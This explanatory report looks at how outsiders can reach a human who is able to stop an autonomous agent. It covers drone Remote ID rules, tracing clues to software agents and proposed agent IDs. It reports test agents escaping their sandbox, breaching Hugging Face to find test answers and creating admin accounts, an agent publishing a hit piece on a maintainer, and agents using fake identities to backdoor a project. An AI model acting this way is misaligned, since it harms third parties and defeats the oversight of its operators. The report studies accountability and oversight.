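# Reachable human contacts for autonomous agents: response times, authority and emergency override

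## What a reachable contact is, and a case where there was none

A reachable contact for an autonomous agent is a human whom outsiders can find and speak to while the agent is acting, and who can change what it does. Driverless cars, drones and AI software agents all act among people who never agreed to deal with them and have no way to control them. A police officer can tell a human driver to reverse, but with an empty car the officer has to find out who runs it, get an answer, convince the person who answers, and wait for the car to move. A company under attack from a software agent has to take similar steps, usually with fewer clues about who runs it. Laws on driverless cars and drones cover some of these steps, but for software agents most of them are still only proposed.

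An agent is a machine or program that pursues a task by acting in the world without a human approving each step. News reports tend to use the word more narrowly. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, based on Reuters reporting, describes an agent as a program that makes decisions and carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight. The wider definition, which includes cars and drones, suits this subject better because a person standing in front of a stalled driverless car and a person watching a program empty a database both need someone who can stop the agent.

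The operator is the person or organisation that runs a particular agent. The developer, who built the model or the software, may be someone else. If a shop runs a customer-service agent on a model rented from an AI company, the shop is the operator and the AI company is the developer. The shop can switch its agent off but cannot alter the model, while the AI company may not know what that agent is doing at a given moment. A third party is anyone whom the agent affects and who neither runs nor uses it, such as a firefighter, a platform or a victim. In a driverless car, the help button is for the passenger, who is a user, and is no use to an officer outside, who is a third party.

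Many things that look like a reachable contact fail part of the definition. A recorded message is not a human. A complaints form with a two-day turnaround is too slow for an agent that finishes its work in an hour. A call-centre worker who can only open a ticket is human and quick to answer, but cannot change what the agent does.

### Contact and supervision

Operators also supervise their own agents, using staff, alarms and software that reads logs, but this is separate from having a contact for outsiders. An operator may watch its agents closely and publish no telephone number, or it may staff a public number around the clock with people who cannot see what the agents are doing and learn of trouble only when somebody calls.

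Supervision and outside contact also catch different failures. Supervisors see what their instruments record and can intervene before anyone outside notices a problem. Third parties see the effects, such as a blocked street or strange logins, and may be the only ones with a clear view of an agent that has left the environment its operator monitors. An operator with good supervision therefore still needs a way for outsiders to get in touch, but their calls achieve little unless the person who answers can inspect the system.

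### Intervention time as a sum

Intervention time is the time from a third party noticing a problem to the agent stopping or changing course. It has five parts:

T = trace + connect + verify + decide + take effect

Suppose a driverless car has stopped across the exit of a fire station, with an engine waiting behind it. Tracing means reading the company's name off the door and finding the number to call. Connecting lasts from dialling until a competent human responds, and this interval is the answer time. Reaching a menu or a switchboard does not end it. Verifying means checking that the caller really is a firefighter and that the car at that address is the one on the operator's screen. Deciding may take a second if the person on the line has authority to move the car, and many minutes if that person has to find a supervisor. Then the order has to take effect, which means the car pulls forward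 or, if it cannot, somebody drives out to move it. Tracing takes almost no time here because the crew can read the car's markings, so the delay builds up in the later steps.

The balance is different for a program, such as one copying a company's customer records overnight. The victim's log shows a network address, someone else's login and a stream of commands, but not who operates the program. Tracing the operator means working backwards through rented servers and stolen accounts, perhaps with help from several firms that each see only part of the route. Connecting means reaching the staff who run the agent, rather than the press office or a support queue. To verify the report, the operator has to search its own records for the actions the caller describes and check that the caller is not a rival trying to shut its software down. Deciding means weighing what would be lost by halting one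 run, or thousands, on a stranger's word. The halt can take effect instantly for a single process, but it is slow if copies are running in many places or the agent has left behind accounts that still work.

Because the terms add, a fast answer cannot make up for a slow trace. California's 30-second rule for answering police and firefighters about driverless cars limits only the connecting term, one of the five. If tracing fails altogether, T has no upper limit. The terms can overlap, though. An operator that pauses the agent first and checks the caller afterwards removes verification from the sum, but will sometimes stop for a hoax. T also starts only when a third party notices something, so it excludes whatever the agent did before that.

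### The Hugging Face break-in as a problem of contact

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents in the test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI had built the models and was running the test, so it was both developer and operator, and Hugging Face was the third party. Nobody had intended the agents to interact with a third party. A duty to provide a contact would not have covered them if it applied only after a company released a product.

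Hugging Face's engineers reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the engineers' dates for the actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is an average of about 163 actions an hour over just under 108 hours. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but the average gives some idea of how much agents like these can attempt during an hour's delay.

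According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's own machines at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. To prevent that, a request from Hugging Face would have had to pass through all five terms of the sum between Saturday afternoon and the early hours of Sunday. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by itself on 13 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face's staff had already stopped the activity on their systems when the two teams connected.

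The calculation below starts when Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but that date is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests 11 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which fits 13 July better. The calculation allows for both dates.

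The notice of 16 July also shows how little a capable victim could find out about the operator. Hugging Face had used its own AI tools to go through more than 17,000 logged events. It could describe a swarm of agents working from short-lived machines, but it did not know which model drove them or who was running it. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement and gave readers an email address for security concerns, but it had no contact for the operator. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* includes a later post by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who wrote that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier lab, meaning one of the few developers of the most advanced models.

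OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer that had read the news and wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI was operating the attacking agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this first message to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference. Reuters' sources, in the CTech article, said the two companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July, which is compatible with an earlier customer enquiry if the sources counted only conversations about who was responsible.

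At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools flagged unusual account activity inside its research systems, where agents in the same kind of test were again gaining access that nobody had given them. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 but still saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials, the keys and passwords that open its systems, among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI thus learned that it was responsible for the break-in, and it said so publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice.

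Set against the five terms, the dates look like this:

| Term | From and to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Hugging Face notices (11 to 13 July); it learns who the operator is (20 July) | 7 to 9 days |
| Connect | OpenAI asks about the credentials; Hugging Face replies (both 20 July) | under 1 day |
| Verify | The two companies match credentials, outside account and server name (20 July) | under 1 day |
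| Decide | OpenAI's internal alert (19 July, 12:03); staff begin stopping runs (17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Take effect | First runs stop (19 July, 17:37); OpenAI has blocked all new runs of the test (20 July) | about 1 day |

Nearly all of the lost time is in the first row. It includes three to five days between noticing and publishing, one day until OpenAI's enquiry, and three days in which the companies were in touch without making the connection. Those last three days are hard to classify. For Hugging Face they were part of tracing, since it still had no name for the operator, but for OpenAI they look more like slow verification, since it had a victim's public description of the attack and did not recognise its own agents in it. If they count as verification, tracing took four to six days and verification took three.

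The rows do not add up to a single T because OpenAI began stopping the runs before anyone had finished the trace. The first stop at OpenAI came six to eight days after Hugging Face noticed the problem, and Hugging Face played no part in it. No third party's request ever passed through the whole chain. The last two rows therefore measure how fast OpenAI acted on its own alarm, with its own evidence and no outside requester to verify. Even so, the agents had time in five and a half hours to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, and to create an administrator account for themselves.

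The bottom row also depends on what counts as stopping. Blocking the test took about a day. OpenAI reported that the related family of research models was shut down by 23 July. It halted all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Measured to that date, the stop took about ten days to take effect. A caller who asks an operator to "stop the agent" could mean any of these, and so could an operator who replies that the agent has been stopped.

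### Recognising one's own agent

A telephone line at OpenAI would probably not have helped. If Hugging Face had acted on its suspicion on 13 July and called every frontier lab, the person who answered at OpenAI would probably have said, sincerely, that OpenAI had nothing to do with the attack. That could have been worse than no answer, because a confident denial would have sent Hugging Face looking elsewhere.

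OpenAI had the relevant knowledge in pieces. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a run of the test that later produced the break-in, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to a shared software service. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, two days before the first of the reconstructed actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) conceded that the leaders handling the July outage had not known of the agents' message board or seen what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

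The alert of 27 June is the most instructive of these for anyone designing a contact. Supervision worked that day in the sense that a tool raised the alarm and people investigated and found the right test. The run continued because of a judgement about how serious the problem was. A call from a stranger would have been subject to the same kind of judgement, with less evidence to support it.

Scale makes recognition even harder. According to CTech, four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, each producing so much data that employees struggle to follow them all in real time. Whoever answers an outside call at such a company can't know what its agents are doing without searching records that cover internal tests as well as released products, and needs an exact detail to search for.

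On 20 July both companies had specific details to compare. Two credentials, one outside account and one server name were enough to establish within the day whose agent it was. For three days the only description had been "An autonomous agent broke into our servers", which could have applied to anybody's agent. An agent identifier, a code that links a software agent to whoever is responsible for it, would be meant to give the victim such a detail from the start, though an agent using stolen accounts may not show one.

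This also somewhat strengthens the case for a contact line. The server name that Hugging Face found belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it, and it is not clear that Hugging Face knew whose server it was before the two companies compared their findings. But if the name was in the logs by 13 July, and if Hugging Face could have given it to someone at OpenAI who was able to look it up, the companies might have matched it a week earlier. The agents would have left Hugging Face by then, but they were still active inside OpenAI and had not yet done the damage of 19 July there. A telephone number would quite possibly have helped, but only if whoever answered had a searchable record to check.

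OpenAI's fixes are mostly to supervision. Its technical report describes monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams on call cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The company is also building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, which should reduce the time needed to stop them. It estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The people who made that estimate already knew what to look for, but even a later page would have come before the alert of 19 July.

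None of these measures gives an outsider a way to reach the on-call staff. The response plan provides for contacting affected parties where appropriate, which leaves OpenAI to make the first contact. For some victims, that is the only arrangement that could work, because account holders who never notice that their accounts were misused have no reason to call anyone. The agents also used accounts on four other services during the break-in, two of them to relay traffic or store data. On 28 July, fifteen days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI wrote that it would continue to notify the owners of those services.

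## Tracing a drone to the person responsible for it

US law gives a drone a number that leads to a registered owner, something the agents at Hugging Face did not have. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) likens this number to a licence plate. But *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the FAA rule that created the present system, acknowledges that a drone's operator, unlike a car's driver, is not on board. The operator may be a few streets away or in another state. An officer therefore has to find out both who owns the drone and where the person controlling it is, and US rules provide a different way to do each. Most of these rules were written when people flew nearly all drones by hand, but they also cover drones that fly themselves.

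### The registration mark and the broadcast

Owners must register nearly all drones. Drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less that fly only for recreation are exempt, according to *Drones* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The *Code of Federal Regulations* requires the applicant to give a physical address, an email address, a telephone number and, if the drone has a built-in identification signal, its serial number.

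The FAA then issues a registration number. Since February 2019, the FAA's *External Marking Requirement for Small Unmanned Aircraft* has required owners to display this number on the outside of the drone. Owners could previously keep it inside a compartment, where anyone looking for it risked setting off a hidden explosive. The rule does not specify the size or location of the marking, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, so an officer can usually read it only after the drone has landed or crashed.

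While the drone is in the air, the officer depends on Remote ID, a signal that the drone sends by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth from take-off to shutdown. Some drones have the equipment built in. Owners of older or home-built drones can attach a separate module, which sends slightly different information:

| Field | Built-in equipment | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Drone's serial number or a session ID | Module's serial number |
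| Drone's position | Latitude, longitude, altitude | Latitude, longitude, altitude |
| Drone's velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Position on the ground | Control station | Take-off point |
| Time mark | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |

The position on the ground is the most useful field to an officer in a hurry. Built-in equipment reports where the control station is, so the position stays current if the pilot walks off with it. A module reports only the takeoff point. Its pilot must keep the drone in sight and so is probably nearby, but may have moved since takeoff.

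A module's serial number identifies the owner but doesn't always show which of the owner's drones is in the air. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones* explains that recreational flyers can list one module against several drones and move it between them. Commercial pilots have to register each device separately. The session ID is a substitute code that hides the serial number from the public but lets officials look up the owner. The 2021 rule provides for it, but in March 2025 the FAA still described it as an option operators might have in the future.

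*Subpart B—Operating Requirement*, part of the current regulations on eCFR, requires the person at the controls to land as soon as practicable if the signal fails in flight. Neither kind of equipment has to send a name, a telephone number or the registration number painted on the drone.

### From a serial number to a name

A drone's serial number is of little use to an officer until someone matches it with the FAA's registry. At the time of GAO's audit, officers had to ask an agent of the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program to do this. In January 2024 the program had 25 agents for the whole country, and they also worked on drug smuggling by air. FAA officials told GAO that the agents typically replied within 48 hours, but a consumer drone can fly for perhaps half an hour on one battery. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this said that relying on an agent would significantly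 delay their response, though GAO did not choose the seven to be representative.

By January 2026 the FAA had built a search tool called DiSCVR that made tracing faster. It checks the drone registry and the FAA's records of who has permission to fly in controlled airspace. An officer enters either the serial number the drone broadcasts or a number read off the drone itself. According to Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR*, the tool returns the registered owner's name, telephone number and address. DroneDJ (2026) reported that officers could now identify a drone's operator within minutes of spotting it.

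That is plausible for an officer who has a login and a receiver, but many have neither. DiSCVR does not pick up Remote ID signals, so the officer needs another device to capture the serial number, and the 2021 rule let police forces decide whether to equip themselves for this. To get a login, officers go through the Department of Homeland Security, where a sponsor has to invite them and assign them a role, according to the FAA's *FSLTT Law Enforcement DiSCVR API Application Process*. The FAA's page on the tool describes direct access as limited. Most police still ask an FAA agent or a Homeland Security partner, such as a fusion center (a regional office where agencies share intelligence), to run the search. The officer then has to wait for an answer, though a fusion center may well give one in less than two days.

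GAO's record of progress since the audit, updated to May 2026, shows that the Justice Department chose not to take part in DiSCVR and has no direct access to the FAA's drone information. This department includes the FBI, which local police may call in when a drone looks suspicious. Homeland Security also promised police a Remote ID app, with an estimated completion date of 31 August 2025, but GAO still lists the related recommendation as open.

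DiSCVR can also search by place. Autonomy Global describes officers drawing a shape on a map to find registered drones associated with the area. The FAA describes a narrower search, by location and date, that returns airspace authorisations. That search can show who asked to fly near a stadium that afternoon, which may explain a drone filming the match with permission, but it cannot show whose drone is overhead.

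An officer may not need to look up the pilot's identity if the control station is close. If the broadcast places it in a car park 400 metres away, the officer can get there in about five minutes, well before the drone's battery runs out, and talk to the pilot without knowing their name. In its comments on the draft rule, the Stadium Managers Association doubted that police would have time both to identify a drone and to reach a pilot some distance from it. This doubt seems overstated when the drone has built-in broadcast equipment and the pilot is on foot nearby, because the officer can skip the lookup. It is more convincing when the pilot is in a crowd or a moving car.

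### What a bystander can learn

A bystander whose phone can receive the signal gets the same fields as the officer, including the position of the control station. The FAA describes the broadcast as public "by nature and intent", but it does not publish the link from the serial number to a person. For individuals who register small drones in the usual way, the public part of the registry lists only a country, state, city and postal code, and the number of drones registered. It omits serial numbers, so nobody outside government can match the broadcast to an entry.

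The FAA may identify an individual owner to a member of the public who supplies the registration number on the drone's body, but it does not routinely do so for someone who supplies only a serial number. A householder therefore has a better chance of learning the owner's name if the drone has fallen onto their property, where they can read the registration number, than if it is hovering overhead.

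The FAA withheld names because people who commented on the draft rule worried about assaults and thefts, the safety of women and young pilots, and strangers tracking where delivery drones had dropped packages. But the broadcast shows strangers where the pilot is standing, which is the information most likely to lead to a confrontation. A bystander can therefore walk up to a pilot but has no way to call, although a call would often be safer for both of them. The FAA could in principle forward a message to the owner without revealing the name, but the 2021 rule does not provide for this. A bystander who does not want to approach the pilot has to call the police and hope that they can look up the owner.

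### Who has authority over the flight

Under Part 107, the FAA's rule for most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, each flight has one remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and has final authority over it. That pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight. An officer who follows the broadcast to the control station will usually meet somebody who can bring the drone down at once, and who can verify the officer's authority largely by the uniform.

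Part 108 would change this for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress. The details below come from the proposal, and the final text may differ.

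The FAA wrote that as drones become more autonomous, the role of the pilot "has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). The proposed Part 108 would therefore require no pilot's certificate and would place responsibility on the company. The FAA's fact sheet describes permits for work such as package delivery and aerial surveying, and certificates for riskier operations with larger, faster or more numerous aircraft. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security. Mondaq contrasts this role with that of the certified remote pilot under Part 107. Flight coordinators would work under the supervisor, and each could oversee several aircraft. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* describes their task as monitoring flights and intervening if necessary.

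The supervisor is responsible for the flight but may not be watching it. The coordinator is watching and can act, but an officer on the ground has no obvious way to learn who is on shift. The proposal's provision on contact details does little to connect them. According to Autonomy Global's (2025) summary, the company must keep a principal base in the United States and give a physical address where the FAA can contact it. The provision doesn't set a time for answering outsiders, and an address is little help to an officer watching a drone circle over a hospital helipad.

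Police could still find a telephone number through the registration record. For a company, that number belongs to an authorised representative, who might be a manager not involved in that day's flying. Whoever picks up would then have to find the right coordinator, who would have to work out which of several aircraft the officer means.

Of existing laws, the US rule for foreign-registered drones comes closest to a duty to be reachable. Before flying one with Remote ID in the United States, the operator must give the FAA telephone numbers where the operator and any representative can be reached while in the country. The rule sets no deadline for answering and does not require that the person who answers be able to change the flight.

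Longer flights also make it impractical for an officer to walk to the control station. If a drone's controllers are two hundred miles away, knowing their coordinates doesn't let the officer speak to them, so the telephone number matters far more than it does under Part 107. Even the controllers may be unable to redirect the drone if it has lost its control link.

### European registration

The European Union registers drone operators, whereas the United States mostly registers aircraft. Under Commission Implementing Regulation 2019/947, anyone who flies a drone of 250 grams or more, or a lighter non-toy drone with a camera, must register as an operator and put the same operator number on every drone. Since January 2024, most drones with an EU class mark have also had to broadcast that number, along with the drone's serial number, position, course and speed, and the position of the pilot or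 take-off point. The operator number identifies whoever is responsible for the drone more directly than an American serial number does, although the corresponding name is still held in a national register.

Europe also has a small safeguard against copied operator numbers. Each number comes with three secret characters, which the drone checks when the operator enters the number. This stops people from reading a number off someone else's drone and typing it into their own, although a home-made transmitter can ignore the check.

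### When the signal is missing or false

Remote ID locates operators who cooperate with it. The FAA conceded in 2021 that "certain nefarious actors" might not comply, but argued that a drone without a signal would stand out, so police could focus on it.

A drone's silence is more suspicious when fewer harmless drones are silent. Suppose one drone in a hundred near a stadium is there to do harm and never broadcasts. If one in five of the harmless drones is also silent, a silent drone has about a 5 per cent chance of being the dangerous one. If only one in twenty is silent, the chance rises to about 17 per cent. In both cases silence is a reason to look more closely, but most silent drones are harmless.

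Some drones can lawfully fly without broadcasting Remote ID. The lightest recreational drones don't need it, and clubs and schools can have flying sites where drones may go without it as long as they stay in sight. The FAA can also exempt research flights and light shows. Other drones lack Remote ID because their owners have not yet complied with the rule. In September 2023 the FAA recognised that many operators might find compliance "difficult or impossible" by the original deadline, and it delayed enforcement until 16 March 2024. On its DiSCVR page, the FAA now takes a much more cautious view than the 2021 argument, warning police that a search without a result does not necessarily mean a drone is flying unlawfully.

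The compliance rate is hard to establish from official records because the FAA does not collect information on all drone flights, and DiSCVR contains only registrations and authorisations. Measuring it would require an independent count of drones in the air, for instance from radar, to compare with the signals received.

Evidence on police use is also thin, and most of it concerns whether police know about Remote ID. The tribal, state and local agencies that GAO contacted knew little about it. During the wave of drone sightings in New Jersey, the East Brunswick police told Fox News that they did not know of any FAA database for Remote ID (*Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*). The FAA demonstrated its tool to officers at a conference in March 2026, so awareness has probably improved. None of this evidence shows how often officers succeed when they try to trace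 a drone.

Even an accurate broadcast can be missed, because Wi-Fi and Bluetooth have limited range. If no receiver within range records it, investigators have nothing to look up later. The FAA originally proposed that drones also report over the internet, which would have let officials detect them without a receiver nearby, but it dropped the idea in 2021 after running into more difficulties than it had expected. In May 2026, the FAA told GAO that the final Part 108 rule would provide a way forward on networked data. *Government backs nearly £2m trial to help police detect drone numberplates* (Ingham, 2026) reported that police in London would test equipment that reads the signals from further away.

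Police need other sensors to detect a drone that sends nothing. A Justice Department opinion of 24 November 2026, reported in IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026), concluded that using microphones, cameras, infrared equipment and radar generally does not violate either of the two federal laws on intercepting communications. These sensors show where the drone is, and an officer might follow it home. Radio equipment could reveal more about the operator by picking up the link between the drone and its controller, but the opinion treats this as more legally complicated, and intercepting some transmissions requires a separate legal assessment.

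A false signal is a harder problem than a missing one because it misdirects the officer. None of the fields that the FAA requires proves that the sender is the drone it names, a weakness that identifiers for software agents would also have to overcome. Someone with a suitable transmitter could broadcast another drone's serial number and a false location for the control station. The officer would then spend the flight walking to the wrong place, while a colleague with access to DiSCVR called the owner of a drone that wasn't flying. The call would establish that the serial number was false if the colleague believed the owner; otherwise, the police would suspect someone who had no control over the drone in the air.

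## Tracing a software agent to the person who runs it

A software agent usually has no identifier comparable to a drone's serial number. Someone who wants to stop one has to start from the traces it leaves, such as a network address in a log, a website's domain name or an account name. Each of these leads to a company that accepts complaints and can sometimes cut the agent off, but getting from that company to the operator is harder. Proposed agent identifiers would shorten the search, but most would provide only a name, and the victim would still have to find somebody who will answer.

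### What a victim can look up today

The regional registries that hand out internet addresses publish an abuse contact for each block, normally an email address at the internet provider or hosting company that uses the block. Staff there can check which customer had an internet address at a given minute, and a hosting company can switch off a server it rents out. These companies seldom tell the complainant who the customer is. If the agent routes its traffic through somebody else's machine, the complaint goes to the wrong company.

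A domain name can be traced to its registrar, the company that sold it. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, requires registrars to publish a contact for reports of abuse. Its standard contract also requires them to provide police and other public authorities with a telephone number and email address that are monitored day and night. Someone with the power to act must review any well-founded report from these authorities within 24 hours. This comes close to a duty to provide a reachable contact, but registrars don't have to open that line to ordinary victims. Suspending a domain name also only takes the agent's website offline and doesn't stop the agent from running.

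Some websites also have a security.txt file, a short text file at a fixed place on the site that lists contacts for researchers who find security flaws in the site's own systems. The standard for these files, RFC 9116 (2022), requires an expiry date and at least one contact, which can be an email address, a telephone number or a web form, but sets no time for a reply. The staff who read these reports may also be the right people to look into a complaint about an agent. However, the victim first has to know which organisation to suspect, and a hobbyist running an agent on a rented server may have no website.

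If the agent has acted through an account, the victim can report the account to the platform. The platform may hold the operator's email address and login history, but it will usually require a legal order before handing them over.

| Clue | Who receives the report | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Internet provider or hosting company | The connection or the rented server |
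| Domain name | Registrar | The domain name |
| Website with a security.txt file | The website owner's security staff | Agents that the owner runs |
| Account name | Platform | The account |

An agent that loses an account or a domain name can often get another. Switching off its server is more effective if the agent runs on only one server.

### An operator who surfaced after six days

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a blog post attacking him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates this to 11 February.

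Shambaugh knew the agent's GitHub account and the address of its blog, but neither showed who ran it. According to Willison's note on *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), by 12 February Shambaugh had asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. The agent carried on. It was active on GitHub without a break for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack 8 hours in, then worked for another 51. The following week, Shambaugh still had no answer, and in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* he asked everyone who used OpenClaw, the software behind the agent, to check whether this one was theirs.

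The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to the operator's statement, quoted by Shambaugh, the agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so staff handling a complaint at any one of them would have had only a partial record of what the agent did.

When the agent reported that its post had drawn negative feedback, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. Shambaugh thought it most likely that the agent had written the attack on its own and that the operator had then become too interested in the experiment to end it. He gave a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack. In either case, tracing alone would not have stopped the agent, because the operator could already have stopped it and chose not to.

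Shambaugh had devised a way for a claimant to prove control of the agent without giving a name. The claimant would send him a unique key in a private message, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This proof is more useful than a name for stopping an agent, because it shows that the person can change what the agent does. After the operator appeared, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. A platform that deletes an account to protect a victim may destroy evidence that would have led to the operator.

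### A test whose subjects did not know they were in it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. In the summer of 2026, it ran a hacking exercise with internet access switched on, and some of the agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to an OpenAI model.

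The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that one agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub and continued to defend itself after somebody challenged it. The project did not accept the code. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI published its first report on 4 August, seven days after the alert, and a fuller one on 23 October.

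The people the agents had approached found out only afterwards, from AISI and GitHub, that AISI was running the agents. AISI could hardly have told them before 28 July, when its own staff discovered the problem. The agent had used false identities, so its accounts did not point to a government test. Knowing the model's name would not have helped much either, because Anthropic had built Mythos 5 but AISI was running it.

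The project's maintainer had nobody to call. AISI stopped the agent in one hour, so if a message had reached the security team early in those 34 hours and the team had believed it, the agent might have stopped more than a day sooner. However, AISI was acting on its own evidence, and a stranger's report would have taken longer to check. Cyber Daily, a security news site, reported that GitHub confirmed the activity had broken its terms of service. GitHub could have closed the accounts if someone had reported them, but the agent would still have been running on AISI's machines.

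### Identifiers for single instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents carry an ID, partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. The ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are facts attached to that string or links to them. For a basic version, the paper suggests including a description of the system and its test results, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. An ID could also name the deployer, the paper's term for the organisation that runs an AI system for its users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

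The identifier belongs to an instance, meaning one user's running copy with its own history. A single chat session is roughly one instance. The suggested format is a system code, shared by all copies of the system, followed by a code for the instance. In the AISI test, for example, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. The label "Mythos 5" would have applied to all 43, but AISI's staff could have used instance codes to identify the nine to stop.

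Instances are not always easy to count. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reopens it, because its earlier conduct is still relevant. If the user asks for a different answer and continues from there, the new branch should get its own ID with a link to the old one. A system that a user retrains on new data should also get a new system code.

Not everyone affected by the agent would see its ID. The agent would send it with each request to websites and other services, and also to its user and any other agents it deals with. Auditors and regulators could get it from those parties or from records. Some of the ID's attributes could be restricted, so that a government authority might see the user's identity but a website would not. The target of a hostile blog post would not receive the ID directly. GitHub might have received it, but Shambaugh would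 have had to ask GitHub for it. Chan and colleagues also suggest putting IDs into the text, images and video that agents produce, but they doubt how well these would survive a user's attempts to remove them.

They also describe how an ID could help to stop an agent. In their example, an agent that recommends films and products malfunctions and floods several discussion sites with spam. Each site blocks the agent and uses its ID to notify the deployer. The deployer receives several complaints about the same ID, investigates, and may shut the agent down and tell the user. Without an ID, each site could block the agent only on its own pages, and nobody would connect the complaints.

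The ID in this example gives the victim the name of a company that can stop the agent and a code that the company's staff can search for. OpenAI's staff had no such detail in July, when they read about the Hugging Face break-in without recognising their own agents. But the ID does not guarantee that anyone reads the complaint, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that deployers could be unresponsive.

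### Linking the agent to a person

An agent's ID may identify the company that hosts it but not the person who set it to work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called identity binding that would fill this gap. Someone first authenticates a person or company, for instance by checking documents, and then links that identity to the agent or to particular actions. For example, an agent's phone calls could carry a tag identifying the person who controls it. An agent can be bound to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both.

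The identity of the person who runs an agent does not have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when needed, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators. In one example of a company staffed by agents, each agent has at least one human who "can answer for the agent's actions". This makes the person responsible for the agent but does not require them to be immediately reachable, since they could answer for its actions in court a year later.

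Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe how such an intermediary might work. Their design came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and standards bodies. It uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers (PPIDs), which link an agent to a responsible person without revealing who that person is. In existing login standards, "pairwise" means that each service receives a different code for the same user, so two services cannot match their records.

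Suppose a travel agency has an agent that books hotel rooms. The agency signs up with a third-party registry, which records the agency as the agent's principal, the person or company the agent acts for. The registry can also store a profile showing which models the agent uses, how they performed in evaluations, what the agent may do and who authorised it. The agent then receives a PPID to show to a booking site.

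The site can choose to ignore the PPID, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the profile. It might check nothing when the agent compares prices, but require proof of authority before accepting a large payment.

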